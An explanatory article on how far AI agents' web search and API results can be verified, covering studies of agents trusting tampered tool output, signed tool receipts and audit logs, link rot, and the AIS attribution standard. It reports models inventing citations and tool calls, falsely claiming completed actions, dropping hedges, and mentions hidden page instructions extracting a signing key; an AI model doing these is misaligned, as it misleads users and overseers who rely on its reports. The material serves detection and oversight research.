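# How far web search and API results used by AI systems can be checked: citations, independent sources and signed data

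## Why a search result cannot be checked the way a calculation can

Many AI systems answer questions using tools, which are programs that a language model can call while it works. Examples include a calculator, a web search engine and a weather service's API (application programming interface, which lets one program request data from another). The model writes a request, other software carries it out, and the result goes into the text that the model reads before it continues. An agent is a system that repeats this process and chooses each call itself.

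If a calculator returns 8,633 for 89 times 97, anyone can do the sum again, but if a search returns a page stating that 4,200 homes are without power, nobody can tell from the page alone whether that is true. The calculator is a *checkable tool*, meaning that people can verify its output by rerunning it or by using a test that takes less work. Search is an *open-world tool*, meaning that its output describes the outside world and nobody can verify it from the output alone. People can only partly check the output of open-world tools, by testing whether a source supports what the model wrote, counting the separate observations that support a claim, and proving which server the data came from.

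### What makes a calculation checkable

The simplest way to check a calculation is to rerun it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) reran all 11,007 calls that agents had made to a simulator, using the same program and database, to find out where the agents lost correct answers. The simulator is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, so the reruns showed what the simulator had originally produced for the agents.

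A rerun takes as much computation as the original run, though, and repeats any bug in the program. Certifying algorithms avoid both problems. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes a scheme in which the user supplies an input x, and the program returns an output y along with a witness w, which is extra data meant to prove that y is correct. A separate checker takes x, y and w, and accepts only if w proves that y is a correct output for x.

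*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of deciding whether a network can be drawn on a flat sheet without any lines crossing. If the program answers yes, its witness is a description of such a drawing. If it answers no, the witness is a Kuratowski subgraph, a part of the network that can't be drawn without a crossing. Finding a witness may take intricate code, but the paper argues that the checkers are so simple that their correctness is evident. A wrong answer goes unnoticed only if the checker also misses the error. The 2013 work also proves that the checkers are correct.

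A calculation can be checked this way because correctness is a relation between x and y, and the checker has both. When an agent asks an electricity company's API about a power cut, x is a request naming a town and y is the number the API returns. Whether y is right depends on the state of several thousand fuse boxes, which no checker has access to. The company could attach a witness, but it would be just another statement about the fuse boxes. Calling the API again an hour later doesn't help much. The number may have changed because the power has come back, or stayed the same because it comes from the same faulty meter.

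Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony. The main question in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) is when someone's word alone is enough to justify a belief, given that speakers sometimes assert falsehoods. Reductionists deny that testimony is a source of authority in its own right, so they look for its justification in perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists disagree. Whoever is right, the reductionist attitude is more useful to an engineer because it leads to a search for other grounds. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, borrows from the Indian Nyāya school, whose word for testimony was *śabda*. His system sorts each claim in a model's answer by where it came from. A claim taken straight from a tool's output gets the highest confidence, while confidence in a claim that rests on an outside website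 depends on the source.

Developers can also record this distinction in working software. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a standard for connecting AI applications to tools, describes a flag named openWorldHint that marks whether a tool reaches external entities or stays inside a closed domain. Its documentation gives web search as an example of an open tool and memory access as an example of a closed one. A tool without the flag counts as open-world by default, and the project advises treating anything external as potentially untrusted. The flag is only a hint and has to be taken on trust, since an untrusted server can set it falsely.

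### What agents do with a wrong result

AI agents may not check a tool's output even when they can. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with tools whose output had been tampered with. The researchers rewrote the web search results for 418 factual questions to contain a believable wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The agents gave the wrong answer in their final reply in 68.0% of cases. The researchers also altered the output of a code executor, a tool that runs programs, by rescaling numbers by up to a factor of two and sometimes flipping the sign. The agents passed on the altered number in 35.5% of cases, although the models, on average, got 85.3% of these calculations right without any tool. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, took the search test on a smaller set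 of questions and adopted roughly half of the false answers.

The two tests used questions and errors too different for their results, 68.0% and 35.5%, to measure the gap between the two sorts of tool. In a more telling experiment, the researchers gave six of the models the same false content either through a tool call or as information from the user. For arithmetic, the models adopted the false content 40.2% of the time when it came through the tool and 1.8% when it came from the user. For search, the rates were about the same, at 75.4% and 77.4%. The researchers point out that the conditions differed in other ways too, but a natural reading is that the models could check the arithmetic and mostly didn't when a tool supplied it. For a fact about the world, they could compare the page only with their memory, which goes out of date, so deferring to the page is often sensible.

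Simple remedies helped only a little. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls cut adoption of false results by about ten percentage points in arithmetic and five in search. Source labels helped even less, with the models adopting 72.2% of false search results labelled Reuters and 72.0% of those labelled Reddit. Users would seldom have known that anything was wrong, because only 4.2% of the answers that passed on false content from search or the code executor carried a warning.

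An agent can do worse with misleading tool results than with none. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept the agent and its prompt fixed and varied only what each call returned. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several pages, GPT-4o scored 65.8 with faithful results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with misleading ones (the scale runs to 100 and measures overlap with the right answer). In a small trial with a calculator, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 83.0% of answers right with faithful results, 52.0% with none and 14.0% with misleading ones.

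This is a harsh test, since every call returned misleading text, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The harm was smaller when only an early result was wrong and later calls could return good pages. In that case, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 44.8 when all results were clean and 22.3 with no evidence.

### Why it matters for oversight

Developers increasingly use AI systems to judge the work of other AI systems, and tools let these judges assess more. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave web search and code execution to AI judges that pick the better of two answers. On long factual answers, agreement with the known correct verdict rose from 63% to 81% for a judge with a bare prompt, but only from 78% to 80% for one with a more elaborate prompt. The method relied on the judge's own reading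 to verify web pages, so a false page could have produced a confident wrong verdict. Access to a search engine is not enough to make people better judges either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) covers two studies of people judging with various kinds of assistance. The assisted groups had no overall advantage in either study, even though the second allowed unrestricted internet search.

The dependence on tools is easiest to see in amplification, a proposal for training AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives those to copies of the AI system and combines the answers. The system then learns to reproduce the combined answer, so the next round starts with better copies. In the experiments, the splitting stops at "primitive questions", for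 which the asker immediately receives the correct answer. This was possible because answering a primitive question meant looking up something like a single entry in a table that the experimenters had generated. If the last question is instead how many homes lost power in some town, the answer comes from an open-world tool. Such tools let an overseer judge more questions, but if a tool's output is wrong, the error carries into every conclusion based on it.

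### From the storm to the sentence

An invented example makes the possible errors easier to place. A storm hits the town of Averton. An agent, asked about the damage, answers "About 4,200 homes lost power" and cites three pages:

- a local newspaper, which has "4,200 customers without power, the utility said";
- a national news site, which reprints the newspaper's article;
- the outage API of the utility (the electricity company), which returned `customers_out: 4200` with a time stamp.

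An answer that looks well sourced is the last of five stages: the event, the source's statement about it, the data the server sent, the text the model received, and the sentence the model wrote. Errors can enter between each stage and the next.

| Link | One way it can fail | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Event to source's statement | The utility miscounts | Nothing directly; corroboration gives indirect evidence |
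| Source's statement to data sent | An impostor's server supplies the page | Provenance |
| Data sent to text received | Software drops part of the page | Provenance |
| Text received to sentence written | The model misreports the page | Support |

Even a routine statement depends on such a chain. Basu gives the example of an assistant reporting "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". The user has to trust that the assistant called the email API, that three results came back, and that the emails are about the deadline, and any one of these can be false even if the others are true.

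A source **supports** a sentence if the source's content backs it. Testing support requires only the text the model received and the text it wrote. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed the usual standard in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), which asks whether a reader would affirm the sentence with "According to the source" in front of it. A model that invents a figure fails this test. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the source is true, so a model that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake passes.

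The model often receives less text than the server sent. Retrieval software finds documents that match a query and passes some of their text to the model. In the search test by Yang and colleagues, one call returned up to five results, each with a title, a web address and some content. The software around the model may also shorten a long document, or supply a table of contents and let the model open parts of the document. How the text is supplied can change the answer. In one case from *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, an agent read a value from the simulator's full report when the report was pasted into its context. When it was given only a table of contents, it never opened the report. It took the value from a file of its own, cut off some digits, and gave a different answer.

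**Provenance** is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the subject, recommends linking the sources, the inputs to each tool call, the outputs and their later uses in a single chain. Most techniques for making this record trustworthy rely on two cryptographic tools, the hash and the digital signature.

A hash is a short string computed from data by a fixed procedure. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits whether the input is a single line or a whole library. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If an engineer stores the hash of the Averton API's reply on the night of the storm, she can check a month later whether a copy of the reply is identical to the original. She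 can't tell from the hash who produced the reply, because anybody can compute a hash of anything.

A digital signature supplies that missing part. The signer keeps one number secret, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the data to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the key's owner signed exactly this data. If the utility signed `customers_out: 4200` and somebody changed it to 420, the check would fail. Basu uses a related method called HMAC, in which the same secret key creates and checks a code attached to the data, so only holders of the key can do either. The software that runs the tools has the key and the model does not, so the model cannot forge a record of a call that never took place.

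Neither method shows whether the data is true. A utility can sign a wrong number, and Basu says his records remain valid even when the tool returned bad data. A session proof likewise shows only that the data came from a named server in an encrypted web session.

The remaining link is the one from the storm to the first statement about it. To test it directly, somebody would have to go to Averton and count dark houses. The closest alternative is **corroboration**, meaning support from more than one source that gathered its evidence separately. If two people each counted the houses and got about the same number, that is a reason to believe both, because separate mistakes would usually produce different numbers. This reasoning holds only if they counted separately, so each claim has to be traced to its evidence root, the original act of observation, measurement or reporting.

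A patient reader could do much of this by hand for one sentence about one storm. But a deep research system, an AI system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations, produces a separate chain for each citation. The cited web pages may also change or disappear soon after the system reads them.

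## Keeping a record of what the tool returned

An engineer who checks the Averton answer a month later needs to know what the agent received on the night of the storm. By then the outage API will return a different number and the newspaper may have rewritten its article. The agent may also have cited a page it never opened. The engineer can't check any of this without a record, so the software has to save each result as it arrives.

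### Pages change and disappear

A web address can stop working, which *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024) calls link rot, or lead to different content than before, which it calls content drift. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) sampled pages from each year between 2013 and 2023 and found that 25% of all the pages, and 38% of those from 2013, were inaccessible by October 2023. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) reports that about 27% of addresses on German university websites turned over each year.

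Content drift is harder to notice because the link still works. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) describes a study of references in theses that found 23% of the links dead and drift in about half. These problems accumulate over years, so a reader who checks an answer within a week will find few dead links. Drift can happen much sooner, since news sites often revise a story about a storm as new figures arrive.

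Web archives fill some of the gaps. The best known is the Wayback Machine, a collection of saved pages run by the nonprofit Internet Archive. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up the 5.4 million addresses in Pew's data and found that 26% were dead. The Wayback Machine had copies of most of the dead pages, equal to 16% of all the addresses, which left about one address in ten with no page and no copy. Another 18% still worked but had no copy yet.

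Local news may become harder to find in the Internet Archive. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (2026) counted more than 340 local news sites in the United States that restrict the archive. Publishers fear that AI companies will take articles from the archive as training data, although none has confirmed to Nieman Lab that this has happened. A later reader might not find a source like Averton's newspaper in the archive.

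Relying on an archive also means trusting whoever runs it. Heise's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports that Wikipedia's editors blacklisted another service, Archive.today, in February 2026 after finding evidence that its operator had altered saved pages to discredit a blogger.

It is safer to save the page when citing it. Scholars have proposed this for their own references under the name Robust Links, where each link leads to both the live page and the archived copy. An AI system can do the same for every page it reads.

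### Fetching a cited page again

If nobody saved the page, a checker can at least fetch the address again. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes this check on the links that ten AI systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answer to 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links did not work. The researchers looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine and counted those with no copy there as invented. These made up between 3% and 13% of each system's links.

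They call these shares lower bounds, but the method can also overcount, because it treats a real page that nobody archived as invented. In the Internet Archive's sample of real pages, roughly four in ten of the dead ones had no archived copy. About a third of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research system had no copy, so gaps in the archive could explain all of those. Four other OpenAI models gave about 110 dead links between them, none with a copy, and gaps in the archive can't plausibly explain that.

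A website may also answer a program differently from a person. In a larger test by Rao and colleagues, with 168,021 links, sites refused the checking program's request for between 6.6% and 17.0% of the links, depending on the model. Most of these sites belonged to academic publishers. When the researchers tried refused pages in an automated browser, 99.7% were live. A checker that treats every refusal as a dead link would therefore wrongly count many live links as the model's errors.

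Refetching is still easy and useful. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker of 83 lines of code and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged. The checker could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because of a paywall or a block on bots.

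To find out whether an agent read a page it cites, a checker needs a record of the agent's tool calls. A working link shows only that some page exists at that address now, and a model can produce a real address from memory.

### What a receipt contains

The *runtime*, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, can keep a record that doesn't depend on what the model writes afterwards. A *tool receipt* is a signed record of this kind. Basu gives a full layout, shown here with values for the call to Averton's outage API.

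| Field | Value in the example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | A unique identifier | Links a claim to this call |
| `tool_name` | `outage_api` | Identifies the tool that ran |
| `input_hash` | Hash of the request for Averton | Confirms what the model asked for |
| `output_hash` | Hash of the raw reply | Confirms what came back |
| `result_count` | 1 | Tests counts and "nothing found" |
| `facts` | `customers_out: 4200` | Tests the figures in the answer |
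| `timestamp_ms`, `duration_ms` | Time of the call, and 150 | Dates the result |
| `signature` | A code made with the secret key | Shows that a key holder made the receipt |

The runtime writes the request in a standard form before hashing it, because the same request with its fields in a different order would get a different hash. Nobody can recover the reply from its hash, so the runtime also has to store the reply for anyone to read it later. If the runtime shortens a page before passing it to the model, it should store and hash both the full and shortened versions.

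Basu writes that the receipt's signature covers the result count, but his formula includes only the identifier, the tool name, the two hashes and the time. With that formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count or the facts without invalidating the signature. Signing every field would make such changes detectable.

The comparison with the answer works as follows:

1. The runtime carries out the call and stores the signed receipt.
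2. It gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key or the full receipt.
3. The model writes its answer and tags each factual claim with a category and the identifier of the receipt behind it.
4. A separate program looks up each receipt, checks its signature and applies the test for that category.
5. The user sees the answer with a trust level on each claim or paragraph, from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

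For a claim taken directly from a tool's output, the program compares the figures with the count and the facts in the receipt. For an inference, it checks that the premises appear in the receipt. A claim that nothing was found passes only if the count is zero.

The test for a claim that rests on a website is much weaker, confirming only that the agent fetched the page. The facts field works for an API because a programmer can specify in advance which fields matter, but a newspaper article has no such fields. A receipt for a web search therefore mostly shows which text the model received, and somebody still has to judge whether that text supports the claim.

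### Who holds the key

The model must never have access to the signing key, since it could then forge receipts. A web page with hidden instructions might also get the model to reveal the key. If the agent can run programs, keeping the key out of the prompt is not enough, because a program on the same computer may be able to read the key from memory or a file.

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) therefore puts the key in a separate process between the agent and its tools. This process removes the key from the settings that each tool's program inherits. If the key is in a file, the process should also run under its own user account so that other programs can't open the file. The design records every call only if the agent has no other route to the outside world. An agent with direct access to a command line, for example, could act without leaving a receipt.

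Basu's HMAC codes are enough when a company checks its own agent. But an outside auditor would need the secret key to check a receipt, and could then forge receipts. Maxwell uses public-key signatures instead, so the auditor needs only the public key. The auditor has to get that key separately from the receipt, or a forger could supply a false receipt with a matching key.

Signing each receipt doesn't show whether any are missing. If an agent called the outage API twice and got 4,200 and then 2,600, its operator could delete the second receipt and the first would still pass every test. An append-only log makes this harder. Each entry in Maxwell's log includes a sequence number and a hash that depends on the entries before it, so removing an entry from the middle leaves a gap in the numbering and a hash that no longer matches.

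The log also combines its receipts in a Merkle tree. The software hashes every receipt, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left. Changing any receipt changes the root. To prove that one receipt belongs to a log of 1,000, the operator needs to supply only that receipt and about ten hashes, from which the auditor can recompute the root. In Maxwell's tests, the software rejected all 200 altered receipts.

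An operator who holds the signing key could still rebuild the whole log without an inconvenient receipt and sign it again. Others can detect this only if one of them kept an earlier root to compare with the new one. That comparison won't reveal a false reply that the runtime recorded. A receipt shows what the runtime recorded, so it proves what the runtime received only to people who trust the runtime. Proving to anyone else that the utility's server sent the number requires a signature from the utility or a session proof.

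### How many errors receipts catch

Basu tested his system on 1,800 invented scenarios in four languages. He planted an error in each of 1,200 scenarios, 200 for each of six error types, and left the other 600 without errors.

| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
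| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| Citation of an address that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu's system wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios and added less than 15 milliseconds to each response. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging differences caught 45% of the errors. Invented citations were the hardest to catch because Basu's system checked them by fetching the page again, which can fail if a site limits requests, blocks a region or changes the page.

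The results need some caution because they come from a single-author preprint from March 2026. The author planted the errors himself, so real ones may be subtler. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types of error average about 87%, and with equal numbers of each type the two figures should match. Also, 5.8% of the references to calls that never ran went undetected, which is odd because looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail.

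The tags are a weakness too. Models added them in 85% to 92% of responses, and the system treats a response without tags as ungrounded. A model that tagged its guesses as tool output could get some of them past the check for inferences. Even when tags are inaccurate, invented calls and wrong counts are easier to catch than mislabeled guesses, because the program can compare the answer directly with the receipts.

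Two later papers change different parts of this design. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses records that are each genuine but don't belong together. For example, an agent might answer questions about Averton on Tuesday and again on Wednesday, and somebody could attach Tuesday's citation to Wednesday's answer. The citation would still lead to a real passage, and the log would still show real calls.

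To prevent this, their software records the exact position of the claim in the answer and of the supporting passage in the source. It also records the order of the agent's steps and the version of the source, then computes one hash over all of it. A checker extracts the claim and the passage from the stored texts and recomputes the hash.

The combined record tested by Hu and colleagues caught 1,275 of 1,280 deliberate swaps. When a swap moved a claim, the combined record caught 99% of cases, while a citation with a separate log caught only 18%. However, the hash uses no secret key, so anyone able to rewrite the whole record could recompute it. Hu and colleagues state that they trust the recording software. They also tried 16 claims that shared words with their source but went beyond it, and all 16 passed the simple word-matching test paired with the record. They therefore keep the test for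 support separate, so that a valid record never counts as proof that the source backs the claim.

Maxwell, whose paper is dated November 2026, looks at claims about actions, such as "I've sent the email". His receipts record whether a call succeeded, was reported as failed by the tool, was rejected by the tool before running, or crashed midway. A small classifier picks out sentences that claim a completed action, so the model doesn't have to tag them, and the software looks for a matching receipt of a successful call.

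In 60 live runs with planted faults, Maxwell's software caught 25 of 26 replies with false claims but also flagged 13 of 34 sound ones. Seven of the 13 false alarms were honest reports that the agent had tried something and failed. Maxwell accepts these because a false alarm leads to one retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt later work. That may be reasonable for an agent that deletes files, but people who see more than a third of sound replies flagged will probably start to ignore the warnings. Like Basu's test, this is one author's test of his own software, and it is much smaller.

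### The Averton record

For the Averton answer, the runtime would store the API's reply, the newspaper's article and the national site's reprint, each with its hash and a signed receipt. If the agent had written that 42,000 homes lost power and cited the API, the program would find 4,200 in the receipt's facts and flag the claim. It would also flag a claim that the API had no outages on record, because the result count is 1. If the agent had also cited a press release from the utility without fetching it, there would be no receipt for it, even if the press release exists.

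The stored copies can also show that the agent reported a source correctly. If the newspaper changes its figure to 2,400 the next morning, a reader who follows the link will think the agent misreported the article. The engineer can show that the saved copy has 4,200 and that its hash matches the one in the signed receipt.

The agent's actual answer, "About 4,200 homes lost power", would pass because the program can compare the numbers, which match, but not the nouns. The word "homes" is a small error. Both the newspaper and the API count *customers*, and a utility's customer may be a shop, a school or a whole block of flats on one account.

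## Deciding whether a source supports a sentence

Some readers would accept "homes" in the Averton answer and others would reject it. If checkers apply different standards, a system's score depends on who checks it, so checkers need a common rule for what counts as support. The usual rule is AIS, short for Attributable to Identified Sources.

### The definition

Rashkin and colleagues first define a *standalone proposition* as a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know the time it refers to. In their examples, "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" is a standalone proposition. "He was 25 years old" isn't, because the reader can't tell who "he" is, and neither is "George Harrison was 25 years old", because it doesn't say when. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies only because the definition includes a time. Harrison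 died in 2001, so the sentence was false in 2010 and true in 2021.

For a sentence s at time t, the system has to point to P, a set of parts of some larger collection, such as two paragraphs of Wikipedia. The sentence is *attributable* to P if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s", reading s as of time t. In the Harrison example, P is a paragraph that gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release in November 1968. It doesn't mention his age, but the hearer can work out from the dates that he was 25, and so would affirm the sentence.

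The time of writing matters for Averton too. If an agent writes "4,200 customers are without power" on the night of the storm, the sentence may be attributable to the newspaper's article. Two days later, the same sentence would be a claim about that day, which the article doesn't support.

Most sentences in a conversation depend on earlier ones for their meaning. Suppose a user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". To judge this reply, an annotator needs its *explicature*, a paraphrase that has the same meaning but makes sense without the earlier conversation. Here the explicature is "Harrison was 25 years old when his first solo album came out". The shorter reply "25 years old" has the same explicature. The reply "the band was The Beatles" has none, because nothing in the conversation makes clear which band it means.

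In the full definition, c is the context, made up of the earlier conversation and the time t. The sentence s meets the standard if four conditions hold:

1. The system provides P along with s.
2. A reader can interpret s in context c.
3. The explicature of s in context c, written E(c, s), is a standalone proposition.
4. E(c, s) is attributable to P at time t.

The third condition excludes questions and commands, since nobody can affirm "According to Wikipedia, have you heard that album?" The first condition requires only that a source come with the sentence. A model could write the sentence from memory, find a matching page afterwards and still pass, so we need a separate test to check whether it used the source.

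### Two questions for the annotator

Annotators answer up to two questions instead of applying the formal definition. They first see the sentence and any earlier conversation, without the source, and answer whether they can interpret the whole sentence. They see the source only if they can, and then answer whether it fully supports all the information in the sentence.

The source stays hidden at first because people who can see it use it to fill the gaps in a vague sentence and then judge the sentence clear. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial for getting strict judgments.

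For the second question, a single unsupported detail is enough for a "no". The guidelines include several worked rulings:

- A response that dates the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904" fails, because the document has only 1904.
- A response naming six basketball players as four-time winners of an award fails, because the document credits four of them with three wins each.
- A caption about "seats" won in an election fails, because the table doesn't identify what its numbers count.

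Annotators also consider whether the source's author would accept the sentence as an accurate account of what they wrote. They ignore whether the sentence answers the question. One system was asked in what era the British invasion in music happened and listed the bands involved instead. Its answer counted as supported because the source listed the same bands.

### How far annotators agree

Rashkin and colleagues tested the procedure with nine paid, full-time annotators in Hyderabad, five of whom judged each example. The examples were outputs from several models on three tasks: answering questions in a conversation, summarizing news articles and writing captions for tables. The table gives the share of annotator pairs that agreed, followed by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

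| Task and dataset | Is it interpretable? | Is it fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation (QReCC) | 96%, alpha 0.91 | 89%, alpha 0.76 |
| Conversation (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 93%, alpha 0.60 | 88%, alpha 0.79 |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 80%, alpha 0.46 | 89%, alpha 0.69 |
| Table captions (ToTTo) | 95%, alpha 0.84 | 92%, alpha 0.74 |

The correction for chance matters because, in many tests, most sentences pass. Two annotators who each passed 95% of sentences at random would agree 90.5% of the time. *SimInter* (2026), a paper on simulating users of recommendation systems, reports that one pair of annotators agreed on 93.3% of 105 claims when the labels were reduced to two groups. Their kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.20. The strictest of the three annotators marked 24.8% of the claims "Supported", far fewer than the other two.

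Raw percentages from different studies are hard to compare. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports 86.1% agreement on claims that cite timestamped segments, compared with 82.2% in earlier work by Liu and colleagues, but some of the difference could come from how many claims in each study were easy to judge.

Annotators can also agree with each other and still be too lenient. Two of the AIS paper's authors judged 50 examples from each of two datasets and agreed on an answer for each. Individual annotators matched these answers on support 86% of the time for news summaries and 78% for QReCC. Most disagreements involved vague wording, and the authors were usually stricter. In one case, a response credited the singer John Mayer with creating a charitable fund, but the passage's sentence about the fund had only "mayer". The annotators accepted this as the same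 person, but the authors did not, even though the full name appeared later in the passage.

There is good evidence that the procedure measures what it should. Excluding uninterpretable answers, a small model trained on QReCC wrote fully supported answers about 88% of the time when it had the source document and 22% to 25% of the time when it didn't.

Text written by people often failed AIS. Only 54% of the interpretable reference summaries in the news dataset passed, possibly because the journalists who wrote them relied on a headline or photograph, or on what sports fans already know. In Wizard of Wikipedia, where the writers were free to add their own opinions, 16% of the reference replies passed. AIS is therefore a stricter standard than much ordinary writing meets, and a system trained on such text may learn to add unsupported details.

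The procedure is also slow. By the end of the study, annotators took an average of 73 seconds for an answer in a conversation and 264 seconds for a news summary. Even at the faster rate, five annotators who each checked a report with 100 cited sentences would spend about ten hours in total, so developers usually use a judge model instead.

### Hard cases

**Arithmetic.** Under AIS, a reader may combine passages, as with Harrison's age. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three *Lord of the Rings* films, and a sentence that gives 558 minutes for the whole trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that the three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions. Similarly, if the utility reported 3,100 customers without power in one district of Averton and 1,100 in another,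 "4,200 in Averton" would follow only if the districts didn't overlap and covered the whole town.

**Background knowledge.** The guidelines tell annotators not to assume anything beyond the text, but nobody can follow that completely. Even the Harrison paragraph requires a reader to work out that "his debut solo album" is Harrison's. Annotators' knowledge also varies with culture and expertise. After collecting ratings, Rashkin and colleagues found that the instructions needed conventions on points such as whether a surname is enough to identify a person. Similar checks need written conventions too, or each annotator will invent their own.

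**Partial support.** *CiteEval* (2025) discusses a sentence explaining that a network hub repeats everything it receives while a switch directs traffic. The cited source supports only the part about the hub, and the model added the part about the switch from memory. The whole sentence fails under AIS. The paper points out that a citation may lead readers to trust the whole sentence, while omitting it makes the supported half look unsupported. The simplest remedy is to write two sentences and cite only the first.

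Other schemes record more than pass or fail. *Where did you get that?* (2025) has annotators choose between full, partial and no support, and separately mark whether the source refutes the statement. This distinguishes "late 1904", which goes beyond its source, from the wrong award counts, which contradict theirs. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) breaks each sentence into smaller claims and has annotators score each one, so a developer can see which part failed. But splitting can hide errors, because two claims may each match the source and still give a false account together, for example if a summary puts events in the wrong order. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole news summaries to catch such errors.

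A source that reads "X may cause Y" does not support the sentence "According to the source, X causes Y". Models often drop hedges in this way. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on rewriting single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Even when the models were asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, between 37.5% and 64% of the results expressed a different degree of certainty. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. One rewrite from a radiology report presented a lung disease as the explanation, although the report had listed it only as a possible one.

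A language model made these comparisons, after the researchers had tested it against 129 people. Those people agreed only weakly (alpha of about 0.25). The task was to rewrite sentences, so the rates may not apply to answers with citations. But the weak agreement suggests that annotators will disagree about a missing "may" unless the guidelines cover how to judge it.

**Secondhand claims.** A newspaper that prints "the utility said" reports a statement without vouching for it. If a model repeats the statement without mentioning the utility, it presents the utility's claim as the newspaper's. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) call this attribution drift in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM questions about 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok, and found unsupported content in 12 of 40 responses. The models added unsupported descriptions of the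 documents or presented somebody's opinion as fact, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers, but seldom invented names or numbers.

The sample was small, one person did all the annotation, and the tools date from the summer of 2025, so the 30% rate is weak evidence about current tools. This type of error is still worth checking for, because a program that compares only names and numbers will miss it.

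AIS has no special rule for secondhand claims, but an output fails under its guidelines if it leaves out important context. Who made a claim is usually important context, especially when the reader has no other way to judge it.

### Ruling on the Averton answer

The agent was answering a question about storm damage in Averton, so in context "About 4,200 homes lost power" means roughly "About 4,200 homes in Averton lost power in the storm". An annotator would accept the sentence as interpretable and move on to the sources. Two reasonable people could then rule as follows.

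| Part of the answer | In the sources | Strict annotator | Lenient annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About 4,200" | 4,200 | Supported | Supported |
| "homes" | "customers" | Not supported, since not every customer is a home | Close enough, since most customers are households |
| "lost power" | "without power" | Not supported as a total, since power may already be back for some customers | Supported |
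| No mention of who counted | "the utility said" | Not supported, since the newspaper didn't vouch for the number | Supported, since the newspaper printed it |

The AIS guidelines favour the strict annotator. Their ruling against "seats" applies almost directly to "homes", since in both cases the writer attached a noun to a number and the source doesn't support that noun. *MedCite* (2025), which evaluates citations in medical answers, leads to the same result because it counts a statement as fully supported only if the citations directly address all its key terms.

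A panel could still pass the sentence if three of five annotators were lenient, because the majority vote would record it as supported and the score would not show the two objections. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) uses three raters and requires only two votes. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to separate unanimous cases from ambiguous ones, which would at least flag this sentence for another look.

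The agent could have avoided the problem by writing "After the storm, 4,200 customers in Averton were without power, the utility said." The newspaper supports every part of this sentence. The API's reply alone would not be enough, because it includes the number but not the storm. To add the exact time of the count, the agent would need to cite the API, whose reply has a time stamp. The new sentence doesn't give the number of homes that lost power, but the sources don't either.

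### Supported and true

AIS leaves aside whether the source is right, so the improved sentence would pass even if somebody had made up the newspaper article.

A true sentence can also lack support from its cited source. One response in the study correctly dated the musical *Carousel* to 1945, but the cited passage didn't mention the year, so the response was not attributable.

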